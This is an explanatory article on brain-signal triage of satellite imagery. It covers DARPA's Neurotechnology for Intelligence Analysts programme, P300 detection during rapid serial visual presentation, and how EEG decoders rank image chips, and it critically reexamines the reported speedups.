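# Using Analysts' Brain Signals to Triage Intelligence Imagery

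## What is brain-signal triage, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Brain-signal triage is a method of searching very large satellite images by recording how an analyst's brain responds to small pieces of them. Software cuts the image into squares, called chips, and flashes them on a screen at about ten a second. Electrodes on the analyst's scalp pick up the electrical response to each chip. A decoder trained on that analyst's earlier responses scores every chip, and the analyst then examines the high-scoring ones closely. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, developed the idea from about 2005 to 2012 through its Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts (NIA) programme. Academic groups still work on it.

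### One analyst's session

A team led from the University of California San Diego (UCSD) built an early prototype and tried it on three volunteers from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. This account follows Makeig's (2007) *Phase I Analysis Report for UCSD/SoCal NIA Team*.

The analyst sits in an office chair, wearing an elastic cap with 256 electrodes and holding a button. The target, or object to find, is a helipad. Software has already laid a honeycomb grid over part of a satellite scene and made an image, called a chip, centred on each of the grid's 16,807 points. Each chip shows a sharp oval patch of ground inside a blurred, faded view of the wider area. When the analyst presses the button, a burst of 49 chips from one neighbourhood appears one after another in the same place. Each chip stays up for 83 milliseconds,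 or 12 a second, so the burst lasts about four seconds. Two dummy images follow, because a sudden blank screen after the last chip would set off a brain response much like the response to a target. The analyst then reports having seen no helipad, one, or more than one, and starts the next burst when ready.

Meanwhile, for each chip, the decoder uses the scalp recording to estimate the probability that the analyst saw a target. If the analyst reported no target, the system sets all 49 probabilities to zero. Within seconds, another screen shows a map of the scene with the searched area tinted by probability. The analyst can pan and zoom around the map to inspect the most likely places. Covering the whole area takes 343 bursts.

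In a variation at Honeywell, described in *Rapid image analysis using neural signals*, Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues (2008) used plain chips of 400 by 400 pixels, each covering ground about 300 metres on a side. Seven military analysts watched five-second bursts, most at ten chips a second, and pressed a key whenever they saw a surface-to-air missile site. The software merged the brain and key-press scores into a contour map, and analysts could zoom into its hotspots to confirm what was there.

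Triage can be a rough sort because the verification pass follows it. *Neurotechnology for Image Analysis*, an earlier Honeywell paper by Mathan, Ververs and colleagues, describes triage as giving up specificity to gain sensitivity. The first pass should catch nearly all the targets, because any it misses won't be reviewed again. It may raise a fair number of false alarms, because a person will look again at each flagged place.

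### Searching by hand

NIA was meant to speed up broad-area search, which means going through imagery of a large region to find every instance of some kind of object. Todd Hughes, a later manager of the programme, described the usual method to Seffers in *Brainwaves Boost Intelligence*. An analyst takes an image of a big piece of land, zooms in, scrolls across the terrain and records each find. Hughes called the work slow, intensive and "quite frankly, not very interesting". Analysts call sweeping a scene in parallel stripes "mowing the lawn".

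One scene that DARPA used as a test case covered 315 square kilometres of city, river and coast. Kruse (2008), in *Operational Neuroscience*, estimated that a trained analyst would need 135 minutes to search it for helipads. The same scene can be cut into about 3,300 chips of 512 by 512 pixels, which would take five and a half minutes to view without interruption at ten a second.

However, analysts spend some of a hand search thinking, and that thinking is useful. Makeig gives the example of a nuclear power plant, which may look like any other large building from above. An expert finds it by following power lines and checking near water. A chip 300 metres wide removes most of those clues, and the blurred surround in the UCSD display was meant to restore some of them.

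Meanwhile, satellites were collecting more imagery than analysts could examine. Mathan and colleagues wrote that most intelligence imagery was never visually examined, and Makeig pointed to the difficulty of training enough experienced analysts, which takes a long time. *Neurophysiological Techniques for Detecting Saliency in Imagery* (2008), from a US national laboratory, described a backlog that grew as collection improved. These statements come from people who were building a remedy, and they include few figures. But they agree with each other, and the test scene makes them easy to believe, since at 135 minutes per scene an analyst would finish only three or four in a working day.

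### The brain signal

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at points on the scalp. The skull weakens the brain's signals, and each electrode picks up a mix of activity from many regions. An event-related potential (ERP) is the change in the recording that follows a particular event, such as the appearance of a picture.

ERPs are small. Mathan and colleagues give a typical range of 1 to 10 microvolts, against a background of 10 to 100 microvolts, and a blink or facial twitch can hide one completely. Laboratories traditionally dealt with this by showing the same thing many times and averaging the responses. If the background varies independently between showings, averaging *n* of them shrinks it by a factor of the square root of *n*. It therefore takes about 100 showings to reduce a 50-microvolt background to the size of a 5-microvolt response. Nobody can search a satellite image that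 way, so triage depends on single-trial detection, which means classifying the response to one showing of one chip. Decoders do this by combining signals from many electrodes instead of averaging many showings.

The ERP that matters most here is the P300, a positive swing in voltage that usually comes 250 to 500 milliseconds after the event, sometimes later, and is strongest towards the top and back of the head. The standard way to produce one is the "oddball" task, in which a volunteer watches a run of letters, nearly all of them S, and counts the occasional T. Only the Ts evoke a P300, and the volunteer doesn't need to press a button. Relevance matters as well as rarity, since an unusual letter that the volunteer has no reason to care about tends to evoke an earlier wave, further forward on the head.

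Broad-area search already resembles an oddball task, because most ground contains nothing of interest. *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting* puts the required share of targets at around 10%. Experiments often use a much smaller share. In *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI* (2025), volunteers looked for planes in satellite pictures, about 4% of which contained one. In *Brain activity-based image classification from rapid serial visual presentation*, Bigdely-Shamlo, Vankov and colleagues put a single plane into 60% of their 49-chip bursts and none into the rest, so just over 1% of chips contained a plane.

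The P300 is not a fixed quantity. Reviewing earlier work for the US Army Research Laboratory, Solon, Lawhern and colleagues (2019), in *Decoding P300 Variability Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, list three influences that bear directly on image search:

- **Resemblance.** A target that is hard to tell from its background evokes a smaller and later P300, while a non-target that looks like a target evokes a larger one than other non-targets do.
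- **Spacing.** A target that follows soon after another evokes a smaller response, and the effect levels off only when the gap reaches six to eight seconds.
- **Workload.** A person who is holding other things in mind produces a smaller and later P300.

The second of these is awkward for triage. At ten chips a second, six seconds covers 60 chips, which is more than a whole burst. If the six-second figure also holds for satellite chips, two helipads in the same burst cannot both evoke a full-sized response.

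Timing is also a problem. The P300 appears to track how long a person takes to evaluate what they have seen, so it arrives at about 300 milliseconds for a simple stimulus and later for a complicated one. In one of the UCSD analysts, the informative moments fell at roughly 150, 350 and 550 milliseconds, and Makeig concluded that there were many partial signs from different brain regions rather than a single "flicker of recognition". At 12 chips a second, a response that comes 200 milliseconds late is more than two chips out, so the high score can be assigned to the wrong piece of ground. Partly for this reason, the UCSD system drew each burst from a single neighbourhood, so that a score on the wrong chip would still be close to the right place.

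Researchers have not settled what the P300 is for. *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* finds no clear understanding of how or why it arises, although laboratories reproduce it easily. Even the role of rarity is in dispute. In *P300 response modulation reflects breaches of non-probabilistic expectations*, a cue told volunteers where a target would appear. The P300 depended mainly on whether the target appeared somewhere else, and hardly at all on how reliable the cue had been. Engineers can therefore use rare targets to produce the signal reliably, but rarity does not explain why it occurs. Only trials with analysts can show which helipads evoke a strong response, because theory cannot predict it.

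### Ten pictures a second

Rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP) means showing images one after another in the same place. Psychologists use the term for rates of two images a second or more, and triage systems show about 5 to 12 a second. Much of the gain comes from keeping the eyes still. In ordinary visual search, the eyes jump three or four times a second, and the analyst also has to move the image by hand. RSVP shows each piece of ground where the analyst is already looking, and DARPA's teams sized the image chips so that the analyst could take in each one at a glance.

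Brain-signal triage works only because people grasp the gist of a scene very fast. In the experiment that DARPA cited as its starting point, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed volunteers photographs they had never seen before for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether each contained an animal. The volunteers' ERPs for animal and non-animal pictures diverged about 150 milliseconds after the flash, well before anyone could respond by hand. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, then trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found no improvement in speed. Completely new scenes took no longer than familiar ones. The researchers inferred that the visual system handles a new picture in a fixed series of stages, too quick for practice to shorten.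 An analyst therefore doesn't need to know the terrain to search images this way.

These experiments differed from triage in two ways. The 150-millisecond difference came from averages over hundreds of trials, which triage cannot have. Thorpe's volunteers also judged one photograph at a time, whereas in a stream each picture cuts short the processing of the one before. People can still find a picture in a stream, though. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* recounts how the psychologist Mary Potter described a scene to volunteers, then showed them pictures for 113 milliseconds each, and they picked out the described one more often than chance would allow. *Attention in natural scenes* reports that clutter makes this harder, but a demanding second task does surprisingly little harm. The closest evidence to the real job comes from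 UCSD, where volunteers could tell with better than 80% accuracy whether a four-second burst of satellite views, at 12 a second, had included an airplane.

Analysts could press a key when they see a target, but key presses are slower and more variable than ERPs, so at these speeds it is hard to tell which chip a press refers to. The early papers did not settle how much the brain signal adds to what analysts can report themselves.

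### Keeping score

Two measures recur in the research: the hit rate, which is the share of real targets flagged, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of empty image chips flagged. Suppose a decoder has scored five chips. Two contain targets and score 0.9 and 0.4, while three are empty and score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If the system flags everything above 0.5, it flags one target and one empty chip, so the hit rate is one in two and the false-positive rate is one in three. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the second target without adding a false alarm, but with real data a lower threshold nearly always adds some.

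AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen empty chip. The five chips make six pairs of a target and an empty chip. The target at 0.9 scores higher than all three empty chips and the target at 0.4 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

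When targets are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. In a scene of 3,300 chips with ten targets, a system with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-positive rate would flag nine targets and about 165 empty chips, so roughly 19 out of 20 flags would be wrong. The analyst may still be content to check 174 places instead of 3,300. The system would also miss one target, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the target was.

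### DARPA's reasoning in 2005

DARPA's call for proposals, *Defense Sciences Research and Technology* (2005), was based on the failure of automatic target detection to match the speed, flexibility and accuracy of human sight. DARPA therefore hypothesised that human vision was "the best target detection apparatus currently in use", and that analysts could get through several times as much imagery if their brain signals were measured as they worked.

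The first phase was to last 12 months. Teams had to identify the brain's response to a target, classify it in real time from a single showing, and demonstrate a system that sorted images into those with targets and those without. DARPA would judge them on how quickly an analyst could view images and on errors, compared with triage that used no brain signals. This is a stricter test than a comparison with hand search, because flashing image chips may save time even without an EEG. Bidders could combine brain signals with computer vision, but DARPA ruled out proposals that relied on computer vision alone.

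So the programme assumed that software was weak at interpreting imagery. Three years later Kruse, who managed the programme, still held that machine vision had not matched human sensitivity and flexibility. Seffers gave the example of a computer being unable to tell a peaceful public gathering from a chaotic protest. This was a reasonable judgement of the software of those years, but it is not a basis for judging current software, now that AI models analyse much of the imagery.

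NIA had two more phases. The second moved the method into software that analysts already used and added more kinds of target, and it aimed to keep the speed gains reported in the first. In the third, Honeywell, Teledyne, and a team from Columbia University and the company Neuromatters installed prototypes at an NGA test site, where image analysts compared them with the traditional method. The NGA was to decide which prototypes, if any, to put into service.

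## How does a system turn one brain response into a ranked list of images?

DARPA's teams built different decoders, but the steps around them were much the same. The system marks when each chip appears, filters the EEG, extracts the stretch of signal that follows each chip and turns it into one score. It then sorts the chips by score, or plots the scores on a map of the scene. The main difficulty is that the brain's response to one chip is still under way when the next several appear.

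### From voltages to windows

One computer shows the chips and another records the EEG, so the recording needs a mark for every chip. In the Honeywell system that Mathan and colleagues describe, the display program sent a short pulse to the EEG amplifier with each chip, and the amplifier stored the pulses alongside the voltages. A timing error of a tenth of a second would match every response to a neighbouring chip. The UCSD team ran its prototype on three networked computers, where delays could scramble the order of the data, so it gave each chip an ID number that stayed with the EEG data until the chip was scored.

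A filter then removes whatever changes too slowly or too quickly to belong to the response. Honeywell kept 1 to 30 hertz (cycles a second). UCSD kept 2 to 50 hertz and added a filter against the 60-hertz interference from American mains electricity. The response to a target is slow, so it passes through easily. In one of the UCSD analysts it resembled a single cycle of a 5-hertz wave, which lasts a fifth of a second. According to Makeig, one common type of filter would have delayed the data by half a second to a second, so the team chose a faster type. This type slightly distorts the timing of the wave, so the team ran the training data through the same filter to make the distortion match.

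Some electrodes also lose contact with the scalp during a session. Every half second, the UCSD software compared each electrode's signal with those of its neighbours within 5 centimetres. If the signal no longer resembled any of them, the software replaced it with an estimate from the working electrodes. In offline tests, the decoder stayed accurate even with its ten most informative electrodes disconnected.

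Next, the software cuts out a window of EEG for each chip, starting when the chip appears. Columbia's team used one second, as Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues explain in *In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor*. UCSD used 800 milliseconds. Yu, Al-Nashash and colleagues (2014) used 500 milliseconds in *The Analytic Bilinear Discrimination of Single-Trial EEG Signals in Rapid Image Triage*, with 22 volunteers looking at aerial images.

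At ten chips a second, neighbouring one-second windows share 90% of their data. Suppose chip 20 shows a helipad and evokes a P300 after 400 milliseconds. The same P300 also falls in the window for chip 19, where it peaks at 500 milliseconds, and in the window for chip 21, where it peaks at 300. A decoder that looked for a P300 anywhere in the window would flag all three chips and several others. The decoder therefore has to find a P300 at the right delay, so it depends on the analyst's brain responding at a fairly constant speed. Showing images more slowly eases the problem. When the UCSD team went from 20 images a second to 5, the AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.93, although the team also changed some of the decoder's settings.

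Blinks need separate treatment because they produce far larger voltages than any ERP. Manor, Mishali and Geva (2016), in *Multimodal Neural Network for Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Brain Computer Interface*, placed electrodes above and below the right eye and discarded any window in which the difference between them exceeded 100 microvolts in either direction. This is fine in an experiment, but in a real search each discarded window would leave a piece of ground without a score, and the system would have to show that chip again.

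UCSD kept the windows and separated out the blinks mathematically, using a method explained below. The team also found that some eye-movement signals helped identify targets, so some of the information in a "brain signal" may come from the eyes.

### How electrodes replace repeats

Because each chip is shown only once, the decoder has to combine signals from different electrodes instead of averaging responses to repeated showings. This should help even though every electrode is noisy.

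Combining signals from several electrodes helps because they share much of their noise. A strong rhythm in one part of the brain reaches a large area of the scalp, so the signals at nearby electrodes rise and fall together. The response to a target reaches those electrodes too, but in different proportions. Subtracting one electrode's signal from another's can therefore cancel much of the background and leave most of the response.

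In an invented example, a target adds 6 microvolts at electrode A and 1 microvolt at electrode B. The background at each electrode has a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 20 microvolts, and the two backgrounds have a correlation of 0.95. At A alone, the response is 0.3 times the background's standard deviation. If the background follows a bell curve, that gives an AUROC of about 0.58, which is little better than guessing. Subtracting B from A leaves a response of 5 microvolts and reduces the background's standard deviation to 6.3. The response is then 0.79 times the standard deviation, which raises the AUROC to about 0.71. With electrode A alone, the analyst would have to see the chip about seven times to reach the same AUROC.

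Real systems have 32 to 256 electrodes and replace simple subtraction with a weighted sum, in which each electrode has its own positive or negative weight. The best weights differ from person to person, so the software calculates them from a calibration session in which the targets are already known.

### A linear discriminant, worked through

Columbia's decoder is the simplest of the three to follow. The group had also used linear discrimination to study why people vary in how fast and how accurately they spot a target, as *Single-trial analysis of EEG during rapid visual discrimination* recounts. For triage, it divides the second after each chip into ten slices of 100 milliseconds. Within slice *k*, it multiplies the voltage *x*ᵢ at each electrode *i* by a weight and adds up the results:

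*y*ₖ = *w*ₖ₁*x*₁ + *w*ₖ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ₆₄*x*₆₄

It then takes a weighted sum of the ten slices, which gives the chip's score:

*y* = *v*₁*y*₁ + *v*₂*y*₂ + … + *v*₁₀*y*₁₀

The table shows an invented example with two slices and three electrodes, at the front, top and back of the head. Voltages are in microvolts.

| Slice | Weights (front, top, back) | Voltages after a helipad | Sum | Voltages after an empty chip | Sum |
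|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300–400 ms | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 14, 12, 8 | 5 | 20, 18, 18 | 1 |
| 500–600 ms | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 12, 10 | 8 | 15, 16, 12 | −1 |

For the helipad's early slice, the sum is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 12 − 1 × 8 = 5. If the early slice has a weight of 0.4 and the late slice 0.6, the helipad scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8. The empty chip scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

The empty chip scores far lower even though its voltages are higher at every electrode in both slices. In this example the weights in each slice add up to zero, so raising all three electrodes equally has no effect on the score. The score rises when the front is high relative to the back in the early slice and low relative to it in the later one. Sajda and colleagues saw a similar sequence in one volunteer, with informative activity towards the front at 300 to 400 milliseconds and further back at 500 to 700.

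The weights within a slice come from Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method that pushes the average scores of targets and non-targets as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each group. In matrix form,

*w* = *S*⁻¹(*m*₊ − *m*₋)

where *m*₊ and *m*₋ are the average voltages after targets and non-targets, and *S* is the covariance matrix, which records how the background at each electrode varies with the background at every other. Multiplying by the inverse of *S* is what produces useful negative weights like the one on electrode B above. Another standard method, logistic regression, then sets the weights on the slices.

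The two steps allow the system to learn from very little training data. With 64 electrodes and about 100 time samples, each window contains 6,400 numbers, while calibration may supply only about 50 targets. A single weighted sum over the whole window would need 6,400 weights, which could easily fit the noise in those 50 responses and fail on the next one. Columbia's method needs only 64 weights at a time, plus ten for the slices. It also counts each of the ten time samples in a slice as a separate example, so 50 targets provide 500 examples. Sajda and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are not independent, but argue that they still carry information about the noise.

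The method assumes that the pattern on the scalp stays constant within each 100-millisecond slice and that each slice is largely independent of the next. If a response comes 100 milliseconds late, it falls in the wrong slice and the method applies the wrong weights to it.

Calibration takes 25 to 35 blocks, each typically containing 100 images, fewer than five of them targets. At 5 to 10 images a second, this takes 4 to 12 minutes of viewing. The same group later developed more accurate linear methods, but these needed too much computation to run live.

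### Three decoders compared

| | Columbia | Honeywell | UCSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 64 | 32 | 256, about half of them in use |
| EEG for each chip | 1 second after it appears | 1 second before and 1 second after | 0.8 seconds after |
| What the classifier works on | Voltages | Voltages | Activity of separated sources |
| Classifier | Linear, in two steps | Support vector machine | Two Fisher classifiers, multiplied |
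| Other input | None | Key presses | Analyst's count after each burst |

Honeywell used a support vector machine. In its basic form, this also separates targets from non-targets with a weighted sum, and it picks the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples on either side. Honeywell's version allowed the boundary to curve. It scored a new response *x* by comparing it with stored responses *x*ⱼ from training:

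*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σⱼ *a*ⱼ exp(−*γ*‖*x* − *x*ⱼ‖²)

The exponential measures how similar the two responses are. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they grow apart, at a rate that *γ* controls. *a*ⱼ is positive for stored targets and negative for stored non-targets, and *b* is a constant. A response that closely resembles stored targets therefore gets a high score.

A curved boundary suits a response that comes in several distinct forms, such as an early version and a late one, because a single set of weights would be a compromise between them. But a curved boundary can also fit flukes in the training data. Manor and colleagues say that linear methods are generally less prone to this error than non-linear ones, which is an advantage with data as noisy as a single EEG response. Honeywell trained a second classifier of the same kind on the key presses.

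UCSD put most of its effort into the stage before classification. Independent component analysis (ICA) is meant to separate the sources that each electrode mixes together, including the eyes and muscles. It multiplies the electrode signals *x* by a matrix *W*, chosen to make the resulting components *s* = *Wx* as statistically independent as possible. This doesn't require labels for which chips contained targets. Blinks end up in their own component, where they interfere much less. However, ICA needs a lot of data, and an hour of training was only enough to separate the signals of about 128 electrodes.

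For each component, a second round of ICA then found 50 templates, typical shapes of the activity over 800 milliseconds. Matching every response against every template produced thousands of measurements. The software ranked these by how well each one alone separated targets from non-targets and kept the best 100 or so. A Fisher classifier then combined them into a probability. A parallel branch did the same for the strength of rhythms at different frequencies.

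The system multiplied the two probabilities. If the shape branch gives a chip 0.8 and the rhythm branch gives it 0.6, the result is 0.48, but it drops to 0.08 if the rhythm branch gives only 0.1. Multiplication makes sense if the two branches make their mistakes independently, and for non-targets the correlation between them was only about 0.13.

The product isn't strictly a probability. If two independent classifiers both give 0.8, a target should be more likely than either indicates alone, yet the product is 0.64. This matters less because the system then rescaled the values in each burst to add up to the number of targets the analyst had reported, which preserved only their relative sizes within the burst. If the 49 products in a burst add up to 0.8 and the analyst reports one target, the chip at 0.48 rises to 0.6.

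Whether ICA helped seems to have depended on the classifier it was paired with. For one commercial map analyst watching 12 images a second, the UCSD team's linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 with the electrodes' own signals and 0.94 with ICA components. The team also tried boosting, which builds a classifier by adding one simple feature at a time, and it did better with the electrode signals (0.96) than with the components (0.91).

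The most informative ICA components mostly had the simple scalp patterns that a single patch of cortex would produce, which suggests that the decoder relied mainly on brain activity rather than noise.

This processing was fast enough for live use. Each burst of 49 chips lasted four seconds, and the UCSD system, running on an ordinary workstation of the time, scored it in under 0.3 seconds using shapes alone, or under 2.5 seconds using rhythms as well. The published scores cannot show which of the three designs was best, because each team tested its decoder on its own volunteers and images.

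### What neural networks changed

In all three designs, engineers decided what the decoder should measure, and training only set the weights. A neural network learns both what to measure and the weights during training. *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) dates the first neural network for detecting the P300 to 2011. A compact network called EEGNet followed in 2018, and researchers have recently turned to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

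The network that Manor and colleagues built for satellite images has much in common with the linear discriminant. Its input is a grid of 64 electrodes by 64 moments in time. The first layer computes weighted sums over all the electrodes, as Columbia's method does, but it uses many sets of weights and applies each set at every moment. The next layer takes the largest value from three neighbouring moments at a time, so a peak that arrives slightly early or late can still produce the same output. Later layers combine values over about 100 milliseconds, and then over the whole window.

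Between layers, the network also sets negative values to zero. Without steps like these, it would be a linear method, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to one weighted sum.

The extra freedom means the network needs more training data. The last two layers of Manor's EEG network have 2,048 and 4,096 units, with more than eight million connections between them. During training, the software switches off some units at random, a technique called dropout, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual examples. Recent experiments also record responses to far more targets. In the satellite task of *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI*, each volunteer saw about 560 pictures with planes and 13,440 without.

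Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatio-Temporal Progressive Attention Model for EEG Classification in Rapid Serial Visual Presentation*, compared a new network, STPAM, with older decoders on the same recordings. STPAM narrows down the data in stages. A small network makes a prediction from all the electrodes, and the software calculates which electrodes influenced that prediction most. It blanks out the other electrodes and passes the remaining signals to a second small network, then repeats the process to narrow down the electrodes for a third. Three more small networks narrow down the time slices in the same way.

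The researchers used two sets of recordings. In the first, a public set, volunteers wearing 256 electrodes looked for airplanes in images shown at 12 a second. Six of them had usable data, with separate sessions for training and testing. The researchers recorded the second set themselves, using 20 students who wore 64 electrodes and watched dim infrared pictures at five a second. The targets were small planes, helicopters, cars, animals and people. For this set, they trained each decoder on 75% of a student's data and tested it on the other 25%. The table gives the average accuracy.

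| Decoder | Airplanes | Dim infrared targets |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia's linear discriminant | 73.4% | 71.0% |
| Regularised linear discriminant | 78.4% | 70.9% |
| EEGNet | 85.5% | 76.5% |
| PPNN, a network that preserves timing information | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| STPAM | 92.7% | 78.9% |

The networks performed better on both sets, and narrowing in stages seems to have helped. STPAM's accuracy on the airplanes fell to 88.4% when it used only one small network for electrodes and one for time slices.

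The researchers appear to have calculated these percentages after dropping most of the non-targets to make the two groups equal. Each student saw 9,720 infrared pictures, but the researchers used only about 1,280 windows per student. With two to four targets in every run of 45 pictures, a student would have seen roughly 650 targets, which is about half of 1,280. In the full stream, a decoder that labelled every picture "no target" would have been right about 93% of the time, so 78.9% is a good score only if the groups were balanced.

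In a real search they are very unbalanced. In the earlier scene of 3,300 chips with ten targets, a decoder that is right 79% of the time about both targets and empty chips would flag about eight targets and nearly 700 empty chips. At 92.7%, it would flag about nine targets and 240 empty chips. Accuracy also describes only one threshold, whereas triage uses the whole ranking, so AUROC would have been a more useful measure.

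The way the researchers split the infrared data into training and test sets could also matter. At five pictures a second, neighbouring one-second windows share 80% of their signal. If the split was random, nearly identical stretches of EEG could have ended up in both sets, which would inflate every decoder's score. The airplane data doesn't have this problem, because its test set came from a separate session.

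The 19-point gap between STPAM and Columbia's method on the airplane images may also exaggerate the progress since 2010. Columbia designed its method for 64 electrodes, and with 256 it has four times as many weights to set in each slice. On the infrared set, with 64 electrodes, the gap is eight points.

Linear methods can still do well on other data. Yu and colleagues' decoder is linear, with one set of weights for electrodes and another for time, but it can shift the timing of each electrode's signal. This helps because the P300 spreads from the front of the head towards the back. The decoder reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7%, averaged over 22 people who each had about 72 targets among more than 4,400 images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of targets detected and the share of non-target images correctly labelled, so labelling everything "no target" would score only 50%.

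The infrared results suggest that the decoder is often not the main limit. STPAM scored less than three points higher than EEGNet. The most useful part of the EEG came at 350 to 550 milliseconds, slightly later than usual, and Li and colleagues attribute the delay to the time people needed to find such small targets. If the delay varies from one picture to the next, the response is already blurred when it reaches the decoder.

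*Disentangling EEG Signals for Visual Decoding* (2026) presents a way to get more out of each recording by separating overlapping responses. Its task is harder than triage because the decoder has to identify which picture a person saw, at five pictures a second. Earlier models treated each one-second window as the response to a single picture and everything else in it as noise. The new model decodes all five pictures in the window together. From a single showing, it identified the right picture 16.8% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier model tested. It reached 68.3% on a benchmark with 80 repeats of each picture, so repetition still helps a great deal. The same approach might help triage, since a decoder that has attributed a P300 to chip 20 would be less likely to raise the score of chip 21 for the same response.

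Li, Wei and colleagues want the decoder to report what kind of target the person saw, for example a civil or a non-civil aircraft. Their 43 volunteers viewed ten satellite and aerial pictures a second, and 6% of the pictures contained a target. The ERPs for two kinds of target are very similar, so the researchers added eye-tracker data, including pupil size. They consider existing methods for this task too weak for practical use, so for now a high score means only that something caught the analyst's attention.

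### A list or a map

Sajda and colleagues define triage as reordering a collection so that the interesting images come first, and they count the time spent sorting as a disadvantage. Columbia's system produces a list in which each entry has a chip, its score and its position in the large image. The list loads into RemoteView, a program image analysts already used, with an added toolbar like the controls of a video player. The analyst starts at the highest-scoring location and jumps to the next highest, and can pan, zoom and mark objects as usual at each one.

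Honeywell and UCSD put the scores on a map instead. Honeywell used contour lines, and UCSD used colours that the analyst could change or make more transparent.

A list gives the analyst an order in which to check the chips, which is useful when they come from scattered places. A map shows where the scores fall on the ground and how they relate to one another. UCSD's chips overlapped, so one helipad could appear in several of them. Their high scores would take up several entries in a list but merge into a single patch on a map. The analyst can also use the surroundings to judge a hotspot, for example by dismissing a suspected tank in the middle of a lake.

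With either display, the analyst has to decide how far down the scores to go, and chips with middling scores are the hardest to judge. Makeig proposed showing those chips again in a later burst and averaging the estimates. This would use repetition, as older laboratory methods did, but only for chips whose scores are in doubt. If 5% of the chips in a 3,300-chip scene were uncertain, showing each of them twice more would take 33 seconds at ten a second.

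## How much faster were analysts in tests?

Two of DARPA's teams reported that analysts searched imagery about six times as fast with brain-signal triage as by hand, and a third reported 17 times. These figures compare a complete hand search with only the first pass of triage, and at least one leaves out the pauses between bursts. With rough allowances for the pauses and the verification pass, the best-documented speedup falls to about two and a half times. In another test, analysts would have had so many false alarms to check that triage might have saved no time.

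### Reordering a pile of pictures

The earliest study measured how well images were reordered and did not include a timed manual search. Gerson, Parra and Sajda (2006), in *Cortically coupled computer vision for rapid image search*, showed five volunteers 2,500 images in rapid succession and used a linear decoder to move the likely targets to the front. On average, 92% of the targets ended up among the first 250 images. Healy and Smeaton explain in *Optimising the Number of Channels in EEG-Augmented Image Search* that the volunteers were looking for a person in pictures of a forest, not searching satellite images.

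A shuffled pile would have about 10% of its targets in the first 250 images, and a person who wanted to find 92% of them would have to look through about 2,300. How much time the reordering saves depends on how long each careful look takes:

speed-up = time by hand ÷ (time to show the images + pauses + time to check the flagged ones)

At ten images a second without pauses, a first pass through 2,500 images would take a little over four minutes. If a careful look takes two seconds, going through 2,300 shuffled images takes 77 minutes and going through the top 250 takes eight, so triage is about six times faster, including the first pass. If half a second is enough, which is plausible for spotting a person among trees, they take 19 minutes and two minutes, and triage is only three times faster.

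Honeywell's first test had no hand search either. In *Neurophysiologically Driven Image Triage* (Mathan and Whitlow, 2006), two volunteers looked for ships and boats in satellite pictures of a port, shown at 10 or 20 pictures a second. The decoder reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91, but its task was easier than a real search. Every empty chip used to test it came from the middle of a burst with no ship, so the decoder never had to tell a ship from the chips just before and after it.

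### Honeywell's sixfold gain

Two years later, Honeywell did run a hand search for comparison. Mathan and colleagues asked seven military analysts to look for missile sites both by hand and with RSVP, and varied which method came first. None of the analysts had used RSVP before. For the hand search, they used GlobalMapper, a mapping program with zoom and pan controls, and took as long as they wished. The average scene covered more than 200 square kilometres.

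| | By hand | With triage |
|---|---|---|
| Ground covered per second | 0.15 sq km | 0.86 sq km |
| Share of targets found | 87% | 96% |
| Average number of false positives | 0.8 | 3.9 |

At these speeds, a scene of 200 square kilometres takes 22 minutes by hand and just under four with triage.

However, the triage figure is just the speed of the display. Each chip covered 0.09 square kilometres. Six analysts saw a new chip every 0.1 seconds, or 0.9 square kilometres a second. The seventh, who did poorly at that rate in training, saw one every 0.15 seconds, or 0.6 square kilometres a second. These seven rates have a mean of 0.857 and a standard deviation of 0.113, which match the 0.86 and 0.11 reported in the paper. The triage time therefore leaves out the screens between bursts, which stayed up for as long as the analyst wanted, and the time spent zooming into hotspots to confirm what was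 there. The hand search had no separate second stage to leave out.

Other NIA tests suggest how long the pauses last. Kruse put the time to triage the 3,300-chip test scene at about ten minutes including breaks, although displaying the chips takes only five and a half. The three analysts at UCSD spent 41 minutes on bursts that ran for about 24. If Honeywell's analysts also took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as the display, their gain drops from nearly six times to a little over three, not counting any time spent checking.

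The paper's statistics contain a slip that matters more for the accuracy comparison than for the speed comparison. Mathan and colleagues compared speeds using an F-test, which measures the gap between two conditions against the variation expected from chance, and they report F(1,12) = 239.09. The second number in the brackets depends on the number of independent measurements. It should be 6 because the same seven people did both tasks; 12 would be correct for two separate groups of seven. The formula for separate groups gives an F of about 240 from the averages and standard deviations, so the researchers probably used that test.

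The speed difference would still be significant in a correct test. The seven analysts searched by hand at an average of 0.15 square kilometres a second, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so none of them can have searched much faster than 0.25. The slowest display ran at 0.6.

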